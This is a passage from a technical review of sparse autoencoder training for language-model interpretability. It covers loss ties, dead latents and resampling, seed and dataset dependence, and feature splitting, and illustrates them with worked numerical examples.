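More powerful encoders can narrow the gap. O'Neill and colleagues added a hidden layer to the encoder of an SAE for GPT-2, which reduced the normalised error from 0.061 to 0.055 while using fewer active latents. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, a 2026 paper, adds that the gap closes only if the encoder is also trained well enough. When Nelson and colleagues replaced a one-layer encoder with a five-step one on Pythia-160M, the error fell from 0.179 to 0.148, but the mean cosine between matched directions also fell, from 0.86 to 0.80. They attribute the drop in cosine to optimisation, which would mean that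 the runs got stuck. Another possible explanation is that a more flexible encoder allows more dictionaries to reach the same low error.

### Ties when only reconstruction counts

Tang and colleagues study the loss itself. They leave out the offsets and the sparsity penalty, and assume that each activation is a sum of true features with directions u₁, …, uₙ of length 1. They then approximate the loss by counting only inputs that contain a single feature:

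L̃ = M₁‖u₁ − Dσ(Eu₁)‖² + … + Mₙ‖uₙ − Dσ(Euₙ)‖²

The weight Mᵢ is the probability that feature i appears alone, multiplied by its mean squared strength.

An activation pattern records which features activate which latents. Within one pattern, the reconstruction is a sum of products of encoder and decoder weights. With the encoder fixed, finding the best decoder is an ordinary least-squares problem, which is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. With the decoder fixed, the problem is convex in the encoder as long as the pattern does not change. Tang and colleagues therefore call the whole problem piecewise biconvex.

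The loss is not convex in the encoder and decoder weights together. For example, with one feature and one latent, the loss is (1 − de)², where d is the decoder weight and e is the encoder weight. This loss is zero at d = 2, e = 0.5 and at d = 0.5, e = 2, but about 0.32 halfway between them.

The approximate loss is zero exactly when Dσ(Euᵢ) = uᵢ for every feature, which can hold even if the latents do not match the features. Tang and colleagues show a case with four features in which the learned directions are rotated away from all four. A case with three perpendicular features, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), is easy to check by hand.

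| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | Features 1 and 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Features 2 and 3 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | Features 1 and 3 |

Feature 1 activates latents 1 and 3 at strength 1, and their decoder directions add up to (1, 0, 0), which reconstructs the feature perfectly. The other two features are reconstructed the same way, and so is any mixture of the three if σ is the ReLU. But every latent responds to two features, and no decoder direction has a cosine above 0.58 with any feature.

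The two dictionaries tie only if we ignore sparsity. The table's dictionary needs two active latents for each feature, while the true dictionary needs one, so TopK with k = 1 rules out the table's dictionary. An L1 penalty also favors the true dictionary, because with unit-length decoder directions, the table's activations for one feature sum to 1.73 instead of 1. But under TopK with k = 2, the two dictionaries score the same on single-feature inputs. Setting k higher than the number of features present can therefore create ties that a sparsity penalty would break.

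### How a dead latent holds up the loss

Tang and colleagues also give an example in which training gets stuck. It has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with weight 1, and two latents. Only the latent with the larger positive input may fire. Latent 1 has encoder row (1, 1) and decoder direction (0.5, 0.5). Latent 2's weights are all zero, so it is dead.

Either feature activates latent 1 at strength 1, so the output is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, so the total loss is 1. Two working latents, one per feature, would reduce the loss to zero.

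A single latent cannot bring the loss below 1. Suppose its decoder direction is at an angle θ to the first feature. Its output always lies along that direction, so the squared error is at least sin²θ for the first feature and cos²θ for the second. These add up to 1 at every angle. At 45° the latent mixes the two features equally, as in the example. At 0° it represents the first feature perfectly and ignores the second, and the loss is still 1. Rotating the mixed latent toward one feature therefore would not lower the loss. The loss can fall only if latent 2 starts to fire, and because latent 2 is dead in the example, training does not reach zero loss.

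The point is a partial minimum, meaning that changing only the decoder, or only the encoder within the same activation pattern, does not reduce the loss. Changing both at once might still reduce it, so a partial minimum is not always a local minimum. Whether this one is depends on the activation function. If only one latent can fire, a small change to latent 2 has no effect because latent 1 still fires on both features, so the point is a flat local minimum.

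This is not true with an ordinary ReLU. Setting both the encoder row and the decoder direction of latent 2 to (0.1, −0.1) makes it fire weakly on the first feature and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.98. Changing only one of the two would leave the loss at 1.

Tang and colleagues also claim that such partial minima are widespread. Their theorem covers any achievable pattern in which each feature activates exactly one latent and some latent responds to several features. The proof is incomplete because it shows that rescaling a latent's encoder row does not reduce the loss, but does not rule out that turning the row towards one of the features would.

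The mixed latent in the original example stays unchanged only because the two features have equal weight. If the first feature instead has weight 2 and the second weight 1, the best decoder direction for the encoder row (1, 1) is (0.67, 0.33), and the loss is 1.33. Changing only the encoder row to (1.2, 0.6) reduces the loss to 1.20. Further alternating updates turn the latent towards the first feature alone, and the loss approaches 1.

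Real features vary widely in how often they occur, so two perpendicular features are unlikely to keep a latent at a mixture of the two in this way. Two features whose directions overlap positively can still do so, because the best single direction for both lies between them regardless of their weights.

An experiment on a real model gives some support for the role of dead latents. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps. Resetting the dead latents after 5,000 steps gave a lower final loss than leaving them alone. The run without resets was therefore stuck at a higher loss than necessary, although this does not show that its live latents were mixing features.

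### How far the theory reaches

The single-feature approximation is guaranteed to be accurate only for extremely sparse data. Suppose each of n features is active with probability at most q, and C is the largest squared error on any input. Tang and colleagues prove that the approximate loss differs from the full loss by at most n²Cq² when q is no more than 1/n. At q = 1/n this bound equals C, which is almost uninformative. The bound becomes useful only when the average number of active features is well below one.

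Tang and colleagues' own benchmark is far outside this range. It has 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time, so an input contains ten active features on average, and only about one input in 2,300 contains exactly one. They acknowledge that their bounds may degrade at ordinary levels of sparsity.

The approximation is especially awkward for absorption, which involves features that occur together. Tang and colleagues start from a pattern in which one latent fires on every breed of dog. They prove that it is also possible for that latent to miss one breed, which gets its own latent. To construct this second pattern, they weaken the first latent's encoder row until the breed with the weakest response falls below the threshold. This shows that suitable encoder weights exist, but not that the resulting dictionary has a low loss or that training finds it. Any argument that the second pattern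 is favored has to rest on the loss, which can be lower with one active latent than with two.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states that its existence results concern what an SAE can represent, not what training recovers. Its negative results are more informative. The paper treats a concept as a set of activations and shows that one ReLU latent can fire on exactly that set only if a flat boundary separates the set from all other activations. If no such boundary exists, no amount of training can produce the latent.

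Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about whether the loss has a single best dictionary. They also omit the sparsity penalty, but use the same weights for the encoder and decoder. They prove that the true dictionary minimises the loss in the limit of extreme sparsity if no two feature directions overlap positively. They also state that it is the only minimiser, apart from reordering its features, when there are exactly as many latents as features.

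The uniqueness proof covers only the case of two perpendicular features, and the claim fails for three. For a counterexample, the decoder directions in the table above can be scaled to (1, 1, −1)/√2, (−1, 1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1, 1)/√2, with the same vectors used as encoder rows. The first feature, (1, 0, 0), then has dot products of 0.71, −0.71 and 0.71 with the three rows. The ReLU sets the negative one to zero, and the other two latents reconstruct the feature exactly. The theorem assumes more features than dimensions, but adding a fourth dimension with two opposite features, each with its own latent, meets that condition without removing the tie.

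Inputs with several features can break this tie. When the first two features occur together at strength 1, the mixed dictionary has a squared error of 1 and the true dictionary has none. An analysis that ignores such inputs can therefore show ties that the full loss does not have. The two dictionaries remain tied even on these inputs in the table's original version, which has separate encoder and decoder weights.

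The activations can be wrong even when the dictionary is right, as the first worked example showed. Cui and colleagues claim that the true dictionary still minimises the loss in such cases, but in their proof they argue only that the gradient is zero there, which is also true at saddle points and poor local minima.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) keeps the L1 penalty but drops the assumption that activations come from true features. He studies ideal dictionary learning, in which no encoder limits the latent activations. He shows that for N data points, this problem has a convex form once the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 latents. Training then could not get stuck in a poor local minimum, though several solutions could still be equally good. For the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, the dictionary would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ latents.

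Dorrell derives conditions that every local optimum must meet at realistic widths. Trained SAEs met these conditions on their training data and increasingly violated them on data less similar to it. This suggests that training ends close to a local optimum. But poor local optima meet the same conditions as the best one, so the test cannot show whether training found the best dictionary under the objective or stopped at a worse one.

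## How a dictionary forms during training

Gradient descent updates a latent only on inputs where it fires, so a latent that does not fire on a feature gets no training signal from it. Random differences in the starting weights can therefore persist.

### The gradient for one latent

Let r = x − x̂ be the residual, the part of an activation that the SAE has not reconstructed. For a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, the loss on one input is

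‖r‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

and the activation of latent i is fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ), where eᵢ is its encoder row.

A small change to the decoder direction dᵢ changes the reconstruction by fᵢ times as much, so the gradient for dᵢ is −2fᵢr. A small change to fᵢ moves the reconstruction along dᵢ and also changes the penalty, so the derivative of the loss with respect to fᵢ is λ − 2r·dᵢ. If the latent fires, the gradient of fᵢ is x with respect to eᵢ and 1 with respect to bᵢ. If it does not fire, fᵢ is zero and stays zero after any small enough change to eᵢ or bᵢ.

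| Weights | Gradient if the latent fires | Gradient if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction dᵢ | −2fᵢr | 0 |
| Encoder row eᵢ | (λ − 2r·dᵢ)x | 0 |
| Encoder offset bᵢ | λ − 2r·dᵢ | 0 |

Training moves the weights against these gradients. The decoder direction turns towards the residual, faster when the latent fires strongly. The latent's response to x rises if r·dᵢ is more than λ/2 and falls if it is less. For TopK, λ is zero and a latent fires only if its value is among the k largest, so latents outside the top k get no reconstruction gradient.

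A latent's average gradient over the whole dataset is the probability that it fires times its average gradient on the inputs where it fires. At the same error, a latent that fires on one input in 10,000 therefore gets an average update a thousand times smaller than one that fires on one input in ten.

Latents also affect each other through the residual r. Once one latent accounts for most of a feature, little of it is left in r for a second latent to learn. With λ = 0.4, the L1 penalty lowers the second latent's response as soon as the residual along its direction drops below 0.2.

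### How a small lead grows

For example, a TopK SAE with k = 1 receives the input x = (1, 0), which contains a single feature. Latent 1 has (0.8, 0.6) as both its encoder row and its decoder direction, and latent 2 has (0.6, 0.8). Their responses are 0.8 and 0.6, so only latent 1 fires. It reconstructs (0.64, 0.48), which leaves a residual of (0.36, −0.48).

With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step turns latent 1's decoder direction to (0.92, 0.40) after rescaling to length 1. The encoder row does not change on this step because the residual is perpendicular to the old decoder direction. On the second step, the residual is not perpendicular to the new decoder direction, so the encoder row changes and latent 1's response rises from 0.80 to 0.86. Latent 2 has received no gradient, so its response is still 0.60. If training continues on the same input, latent 1's response approaches 1 and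 its lead over latent 2 approaches 0.4, double the initial 0.2.

The lead does not always last. Both latents may also fire on other inputs, and updates from those inputs can change how they respond to this one.

### Three starts for two latents

A second example shows how initialization can determine whether training leads to a harmless difference or a bad outcome. Each input contains one of two features, (1, 0) or (0, 1), at strength 1. The SAE has two ReLU latents, no sparsity penalty, and all offsets fixed at zero. Each latent's encoder row starts out equal to its decoder direction.

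| Run | Latent 1 starts at | Latent 2 starts at | Latent 1 fires on | Latent 2 fires on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
| B | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | Feature 2 | Feature 1 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | Feature 1 | Feature 1 |

In run A, latent 1 trains only on the first feature and latent 2 only on the second. Their decoder directions turn to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss falls to zero. Run B learns the same dictionary with the latents swapped, so reordering them makes the two dictionaries identical.

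In run C, both latents fire on the first feature and share its reconstruction, but neither fires on the second. Each update to a latent's encoder row is a multiple of an input on which that latent fires. Here that input is always (1, 0), so the second entries of the two rows stay at −0.6 and −0.8, and the second feature's squared error stays at 1 however long training runs. Run C therefore remains at a dictionary that scores worse on the objective than those of runs A and B.

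This exact failure is unlikely in a wide ReLU dictionary. A random encoder row has a 50% chance of responding negatively to a given feature, so the chance that 100 independent rows all respond negatively is about 1 in 10³⁰. A sparsity limit makes neglect much more likely, because a positive response is no longer enough for a latent to get a reconstruction gradient. With 16,384 latents and k = 64, at most 0.4% of the dictionary gets one from any one input.

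### Dead latents and how to revive them

A latent that fires on no input gets no gradient. In a ReLU SAE with the encoder described earlier, whether a latent fires on a given input depends only on its own encoder row and offset. Once these stop changing, a dead latent stays dead as long as the data stay the same. A dead TopK latent can start firing again if the responses of the latents ranked above it fall, but the reconstruction loss does not train it to do so.

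Bricken and colleagues' remedy was resampling, which gives dead latents new weights during training. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, used a version with these steps:

1. Every 2,500 updates, list the latents that have not fired recently. The window was 1,000 updates for JumpReLU SAEs and 100 for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.
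2. Point the decoder direction of each listed latent along a residual, so that it starts from something the SAE currently misses.
3. Reset the optimiser's running averages of past gradients for the new decoder weights, since they describe the old ones.
4. Stop resampling after 80% of training, which leaves the last replacements time to settle.

The auxiliary loss that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues introduced in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) works continuously instead. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the version they used:

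1. Mark a latent as dead once it has been silent for more than 20 consecutive batches, or about 164,000 activations.
2. Reconstruct the batch as usual and compute the residual r.
3. Select the dead latents with the largest activations on this batch, although the main reconstruction leaves them out.
4. Use their decoder directions to reconstruct r, and add the error of that second reconstruction to the training loss.

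The selected latents then get gradients of the same form as before, with the residual in place of the input. Ghosh and colleagues weighted this extra loss term by 1/32 in their BatchTopK runs, which keeps it small relative to the main loss.

Tang and colleagues write the auxiliary loss with the full activation x as the target instead of the residual r. This would train dead latents on the directions that dominate the activations, and live latents already cover most of those directions. The residual is the better target for filling gaps in the dictionary.

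A third method keeps latents from dying. Vafaii and colleagues tested the MinFire rule for BatchTopK, which reserves a place for each latent's strongest positive activation in a batch, then fills the remaining places with the largest remaining activations. Their batches had 46,080 places (1,024 inputs with an average of 45 active latents each), so with 16,384 latents, the reserved places could take up more than a third of the total. They applied the rule for the first 90% of training and then returned to ordinary BatchTopK.

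The most direct test on a large model is the resampling experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, in which resetting dead latents lowered the final loss. Tang and colleagues interpret this result as an escape from partial minima. However, the experiment compares just one training curve with resampling to one without, and training covered only about 123 million activations for 131,072 latents. Resampling helped over a run of that length, but a longer run would be needed to tell whether ordinary training was permanently stuck or only slower.

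An SAE with no dead latents can still learn a poor dictionary, because live latents can point in the wrong direction. Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on synthetic data with known features, matched learned directions one-to-one with true ones, and measured the mean cosine between them. With 768-dimensional inputs, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had no dead latents in any of three runs but averaged about 0.60, while BatchTopK SAEs had 39 to 49 dead latents and averaged about 0.73.

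Latents died more often in the same study when the dictionary had one latent for each of 16,384 true features. In the first two BatchTopK runs, 1,577 and 1,733 latents died, about a tenth of the dictionary. Runs that added MinFire or resampling recovered the true features substantially better, but Vafaii and colleagues also changed the sparsity and the learning-rate schedule, so revival may explain only part of the improvement.

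### Why rare features take longer

A latent for a rare feature can learn slowly even when it is alive, because its average gradient is smaller the less often it fires. Vafaii and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which the activations are known and only the decoder is learning. In that case, ordinary gradient descent takes at least ρmax/ρmin times as long to remove a given share of the error in its slowest direction as in its fastest, where ρmax and ρmin are the highest and lowest probabilities of being active among the latents.

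In their synthetic data, feature probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4. If the latents fire as often as the features occur, the ratio is at least 800. Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, rescales each weight's update by the typical size of its past gradients. If this rescaling also stays fixed near the best decoder, the guaranteed gap falls to the square root of the ratio, or about 28. These figures cover only the last stage of learning a feature, after a latent has found it.

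Natural-gradient learning removes this factor by dividing each update by a measure of how strongly the weights affect the model's predictions. Vafaii and colleagues based a model called BeFOND on it. BeFOND has no encoder and finds each input's activations by repeatedly correcting them. After 1,000 updates on the synthetic data, its mean cosine similarity with the true features was 0.50. Two versions that trained the decoder with ordinary gradients were still below 0.50 after 100,000 updates. One of them found its activations the same way as BeFOND, so the difference probably comes mostly from the learning rule, although each version had its own tuned settings.

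BeFOND also needed little data on Gemma 2 2B. With 524,288 latents and about 6 million training tokens, it matched an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, at detecting concepts from a single latent. Google had trained that SAE on 8 billion tokens. Some of the data that SAEs ordinarily need may therefore compensate for slow learning and inaccurate encoders. This comparison doesn't account for computing time. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK over the stretch of training that Vafaii and colleagues timed.

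*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) controls firing rates directly. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the method divides latents into groups, gives each group a target frequency, and adjusts the encoder offsets until the latents fire about that often. Judging by the gradient formula, this could help because a higher offset makes a silent latent fire on more inputs and so learn from more of them, while a lower offset restricts a latent that fires on too many different things. Gerasimov and colleagues credit the method with improving consistency between runs.

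### What longer training changes

Dictionaries from two training runs at first become more alike as training continues, as we would expect if they differed only because neither run had finished learning. Song and colleagues trained seven SAE types on Pythia-160M and found that PW-MCC rose steadily over training. PW-MCC is the mean cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one across two dictionaries. BatchTopK began below the Gated SAE but later overtook it, and its score had not levelled off after 250,000 steps. The ranking of SAE types by consistency therefore depends partly on when training stops.

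Gerasimov and colleagues measured the unstable share, the fraction of latents that reappear in at most 5% of other runs, over a much longer range of training, using TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 with budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then leveled off at about 8%. It was 9.8% in their standard runs of 1 billion tokens, so ten times as much training lowered the share by only about a fifth. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

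The runs at each budget differed only in their starting weights, so the plateau is good evidence that some seed dependence would remain after any practical amount of training, at least in this setting. The plateau does not show why, because a latent would stay where it is whether it was stuck in a poor position or represented one of several equally good choices.

### What more data changes

Adding data usually also means adding updates, so their effects are hard to separate. In an October 2026 study, Ghosh and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of data. They trained SAEs on 1%, 5% or 10% of a stream of 500 million activations and compared them with a reference trained on the full stream. The table shows the percentage of latents shared with the reference under the strict rule, which requires both encoder and decoder directions to match.

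| Model and SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

The shared percentage rises with data in all six rows, and none has clearly levelled off by 50 million. Reconstruction converges much sooner. One measure of reconstruction is the share of its predictive performance that the language model keeps when reconstructions replace the original activations. For BatchTopK on Gemma, this share was on average only 0.007 lower with 5 million activations than with 500 million, and 0.002 lower with 50 million. An SAE can therefore reconstruct almost as well as the reference while nearly all its latents fail the strict match,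 so a flat reconstruction curve is weak evidence that the dictionary has settled.

It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the amount of data alone. Ghosh and colleagues write that they held the number of optimisation steps fixed, but also that training used each selected activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches, compared with 244,000 for the full run. If the smaller runs made only that many updates, the table combines the effects of less data and less training, and the smallest run would have ended before completing its 5,000-step sparsity warm-up.

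If the runs shared a starting seed, as their matching indices suggest, a ReLU latent that was dead from the start in both runs would still point in its original direction and count as shared. This could also inflate the values in the ReLU rows, especially at 5 million. It is less of a problem for BatchTopK, where the auxiliary loss keeps moving dead latents.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on part of a dataset and on all of it converge as both sets of data grow, apart from the order of their latents. The proof assumes that the objective has only one best dictionary and that training gets arbitrarily close to it. More data removes differences due to sampling, but two runs can still produce different dictionaries if either assumption fails.

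### Starting weights

Many SAEs start with the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction. Vafaii and colleagues note that the Gemma Scope SAEs started this way. If the encoder row and decoder direction are instead initialized independently at random, they are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so the latent fires on one direction and adds an unrelated one to the reconstruction. Gradient descent first has to align them. Starting them equal skips this stage, but the shared direction is still random, so the outcome can still depend on the seed.

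Using the same seed for several SAEs makes them easier to compare, because latent 17, for example, starts out the same in every run. For the same reason, overlap between these runs is weak evidence that a run with a different seed would learn the same latents.

A warm start initializes a dictionary with directions that earlier runs have learned. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, estimated how often each one reappears between runs, and used selections from the pool to initialize new dictionaries of 16,384 latents. After brief further training, the dictionaries initialized with the most reproducible latents reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, while those initialized with the least reproducible latents remained much worse. The objective was the same, so the gap came from the initialization, though longer training might have narrowed it.

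Further training also made some reproducible latents less reproducible. Incomplete training alone does not easily explain this, because the additional training moved latents away from directions that most runs learn. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction. If so, the training objective accounts for part of the instability.

### Changing the dataset

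The dictionary also depends on the text used to collect the language model's activations. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a LessWrong post, compares TopK SAEs, each with 12,288 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. It uses nearest-neighbour matching, so its figures somewhat overstate how well the dictionaries match.

| What differed | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Seed only, OpenWebText | 54.9% |
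| Seed only, TinyStories | 55.7% |
| Dataset: Pile and RedPajama | 29.5% |
| Dataset: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.6% |
| Dataset: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.5% |
| Dataset: Pile and TinyStories | 11.5% |
| Dataset: RedPajama and TinyStories | 6.2% |

TinyStories contains simple synthetic stories, while the other three datasets are broad and consist largely of web text. The three pairs that include TinyStories overlap least, but even SAEs trained on two broad datasets had about half as many matches as SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds. The post lists the same seed for the RedPajama and Pile SAEs, so different starting weights do not explain that result.

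When two SAEs differ only in their random seed, they share the same objective, so any disagreement between their dictionaries is path dependence. Training on a different dataset also changes the objective, because the loss is an average over the data, and the best dictionary for children's stories may not be the best one for web pages. Using latents for legal language or computer code would do little to reduce the loss of an SAE trained on TinyStories, even if GPT-2 represents both.

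## How one feature splits into several latents

The dictionary with the lowest loss depends on how many latents it has, even if the data stay the same. Bricken and colleagues saw this in dictionaries they trained on a one-layer transformer. With 512 latents, a single latent fired on all base64 text, which encodes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, three latents covered the same text. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings and found readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents. Bricken and colleagues named this division of one latent into several "feature splitting".

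Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the language model has many fine-grained features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary represents each cluster with one latent. A rival view is that the model's features are broader, and that the SAE combines them into narrow latents because this makes its activations sparser.

Researchers use "splitting" for at least three outcomes. In a wider dictionary, several narrower latents may replace a broad one, as with the latent for base64 text. Several latents may also represent the same feature with no meaningful difference between them. Or each latent may cover part of a continuous feature, such as the time of year.

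### Why narrower latents lower the loss

Suppose that base64 digits and letters are equally common, and that digits produce the model activation (1, 0.5) and letters produce (1, −0.5). The table compares three dictionaries under an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4. For each dictionary, it uses the latent activations that minimize the loss, all of which a ReLU encoder can produce.

| Latents | Decoder directions | Active per input | Loss |
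|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.61 |
| Base64, digits, letters | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 2 | 0.52 |
| Digits, letters | (0.89, 0.45), (0.89, −0.45) | 1 | 0.41 |

The single broad latent doesn't distinguish digits from letters. Keeping it and adding a latent for each makes the distinction, but then two latents fire on every input. The two narrow latents alone make the distinction with only one active at a time. They also do better under TopK with k = 1, where they leave no error and the broad latent leaves an error of 0.25.

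Dorrell shows that with unlimited width and ideal activations, an L1 penalty favours splitting as long as any input activates two latents with different directions. At the best activations, the gradient for each active latent is zero, which gives r·d = λ/2, where r is the residual and d is the latent's direction. A residual of length λ/2 can satisfy this for only one direction, so with two directions the residual must be longer. Adding a latent that points along r then lowers the loss.

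Splitting ends when each input activates at most one latent. Inputs on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share a latent. For example, when Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, only four latents fired, one for each arm.

Dorrell also proves that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that fires on all dogs and another that fires only on labradors, unless their directions are identical. The proof does not rule out latents for separate breeds, because they never fire together. It uses his conditions for a local optimum, which trained SAEs met on their training data.

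Narrower latents give a lower training loss when a feature has distinguishable sub-cases and the dictionary has spare latents. Longer training or a different seed would not restore the broad latent.

Results in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also suggest that the training objective causes splitting. The number of live latents in transcoders grew roughly in proportion to width between about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and a further check indicated that the growth came from splitting rather than new features. A method that decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations levelled off at 6,500 to 7,000 live components, even when more were available. This suggests that the model does not contain an ever-growing number of parts, although the weight-based method could be missing fine distinctions.

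### Testing for a split

To detect splits in real SAEs, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use a property with known labels, the first letter of a token. Their test relies on probes, which are simple linear classifiers:

1. Train a probe on the latents to predict whether a token starts with, for example, L. Use an L1 penalty to push most of the probe's weights to zero.
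2. Keep the k latents with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on those alone.
3. Increase k one step at a time and record the F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.
4. Count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, F1 for the letter L rose clearly from k = 1 to k = 2, while F1 for N stayed almost flat. Latent 7112 fired on tokens starting with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 on tokens starting with a capital L. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found more splits at lower L0, as we would expect if sparsity causes splitting.

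They chose the 0.03 threshold after looking at cases like the letter L, where F1 jumped by 0.05 to 0.1. This threshold misses small splits. If one latent makes no false positives and misses only a single sub-case, adding a latent for that sub-case raises F1 enough only if the sub-case covers at least 6% of the letter's tokens. The test also misses duplicate latents that fire on the same inputs, because the second latent adds no information.

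### Near-duplicate latents

Exact duplicates have a different cause. If two latents share a decoder direction, an L1 penalty depends only on the sum of their activations, so activations of 1.5 and 0.5 incur the same penalty as a single activation of 2. Under TopK, a duplicate wastes one of the k places whenever both fire. A duplicate can lower the loss only if its encoder row detects inputs that the other latent's encoder row handles badly.

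Otherwise, two duplicate latents do only as well as one when the dictionary has nothing else to learn. If the dictionary still lacks a useful feature, the duplicates are a sign that training got stuck, as in run C of the earlier example, where both latents learned the first feature, leaving the second unlearned.

However, latents that look redundant to a person can still lower the loss. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) tests this with two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss (error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary of two latents, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The data have only two true features, so the extra latents must be fitting random scatter within the clusters.

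The same paper found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. The order in which two names appear in a sentence has only two possible values, yet it was split across at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning, and the sets barely overlapped. Shi and colleagues know of no study that shows whether these latents have different roles in the model. The objective may favour this kind of splitting too, even though people see no meaning in the resulting latents.

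### Dividing a continuous feature

An SAE can reduce its loss by dividing a continuous feature among several latents, even though the feature has no natural sub-cases. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points around a circle, using an L1 penalty. As they added latents, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slowly until there were dozens.

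In a TopK SAE with k = 1 and latents evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, an input at an angle θ from its nearest latent has a squared error of sin²θ. The average error falls from 0.18 with four latents to 0.05 with eight and 0.006 with 24.

Latents that cover a common circle can't also represent rarer features. Going from eight latents to 24 lowers the loss on each input that contains the circle by about 0.0028 per extra latent. If the circle appears in 10% of inputs, each extra latent lowers the average loss more than a latent for a separate feature of strength 1 that appears in fewer than one input in 3,600.

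Michaud and colleagues extend this reasoning to a whole dictionary. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a continuous feature falls as n^−β when n latents cover it. If β is smaller than α, continuous features take up a growing share of the dictionary. In a simulation with a single continuous feature, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

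Nobody knows the values of α and β for a real model, so this may not happen in practice. When Michaud and colleagues also let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs soon stopped splitting the feature into more latents. However, according to Shi and colleagues, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, reconstruction of curved features kept improving even with many more latents than the features have dimensions. Most dictionaries represented calendar years with some latents for the decade and others for the final digit.

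### What a wider dictionary adds

A wider dictionary may also learn features that a narrower one lacks, so not every extra latent comes from a split. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, separate the two cases by stitching, which means adding latents from a wide SAE to a narrow one. Adding a latent should lower the narrow SAE's reconstruction error if the latent carries new information, and raise it if the latent repeats existing information, because the reconstruction then includes the same content twice.

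They applied this to eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Latents usually lowered the error if their cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower SAE was below 0.7, and usually raised it if they had a closer match. By this rule, 657 latents in the 1,536-latent SAE were new compared with the smallest SAE. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match had a cosine similarity of about 0.3.

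Adding all 657 new latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The 1,536-latent SAE's error is 18% lower than the smallest SAE's, so the new latents account for about half of its advantage. The rest must come from replacing the other latents with their counterparts in the wider SAE. These swaps also almost always reduced the number of active latents, as expected from splitting.

Seed differences probably explain little of this. When Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same width trained with different seeds, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7.

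The boundary between new and split latents is less clear than the rule implies, because similarity varies continuously. For Gemma 2 2B, the best threshold was 0.4. A split latent can also look new. In the base64 example, this would happen if the part specific to digits were slightly stronger than the part shared with letters, because the digit latent's cosine with the broad latent would then fall below 0.7.

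### Taking latents apart

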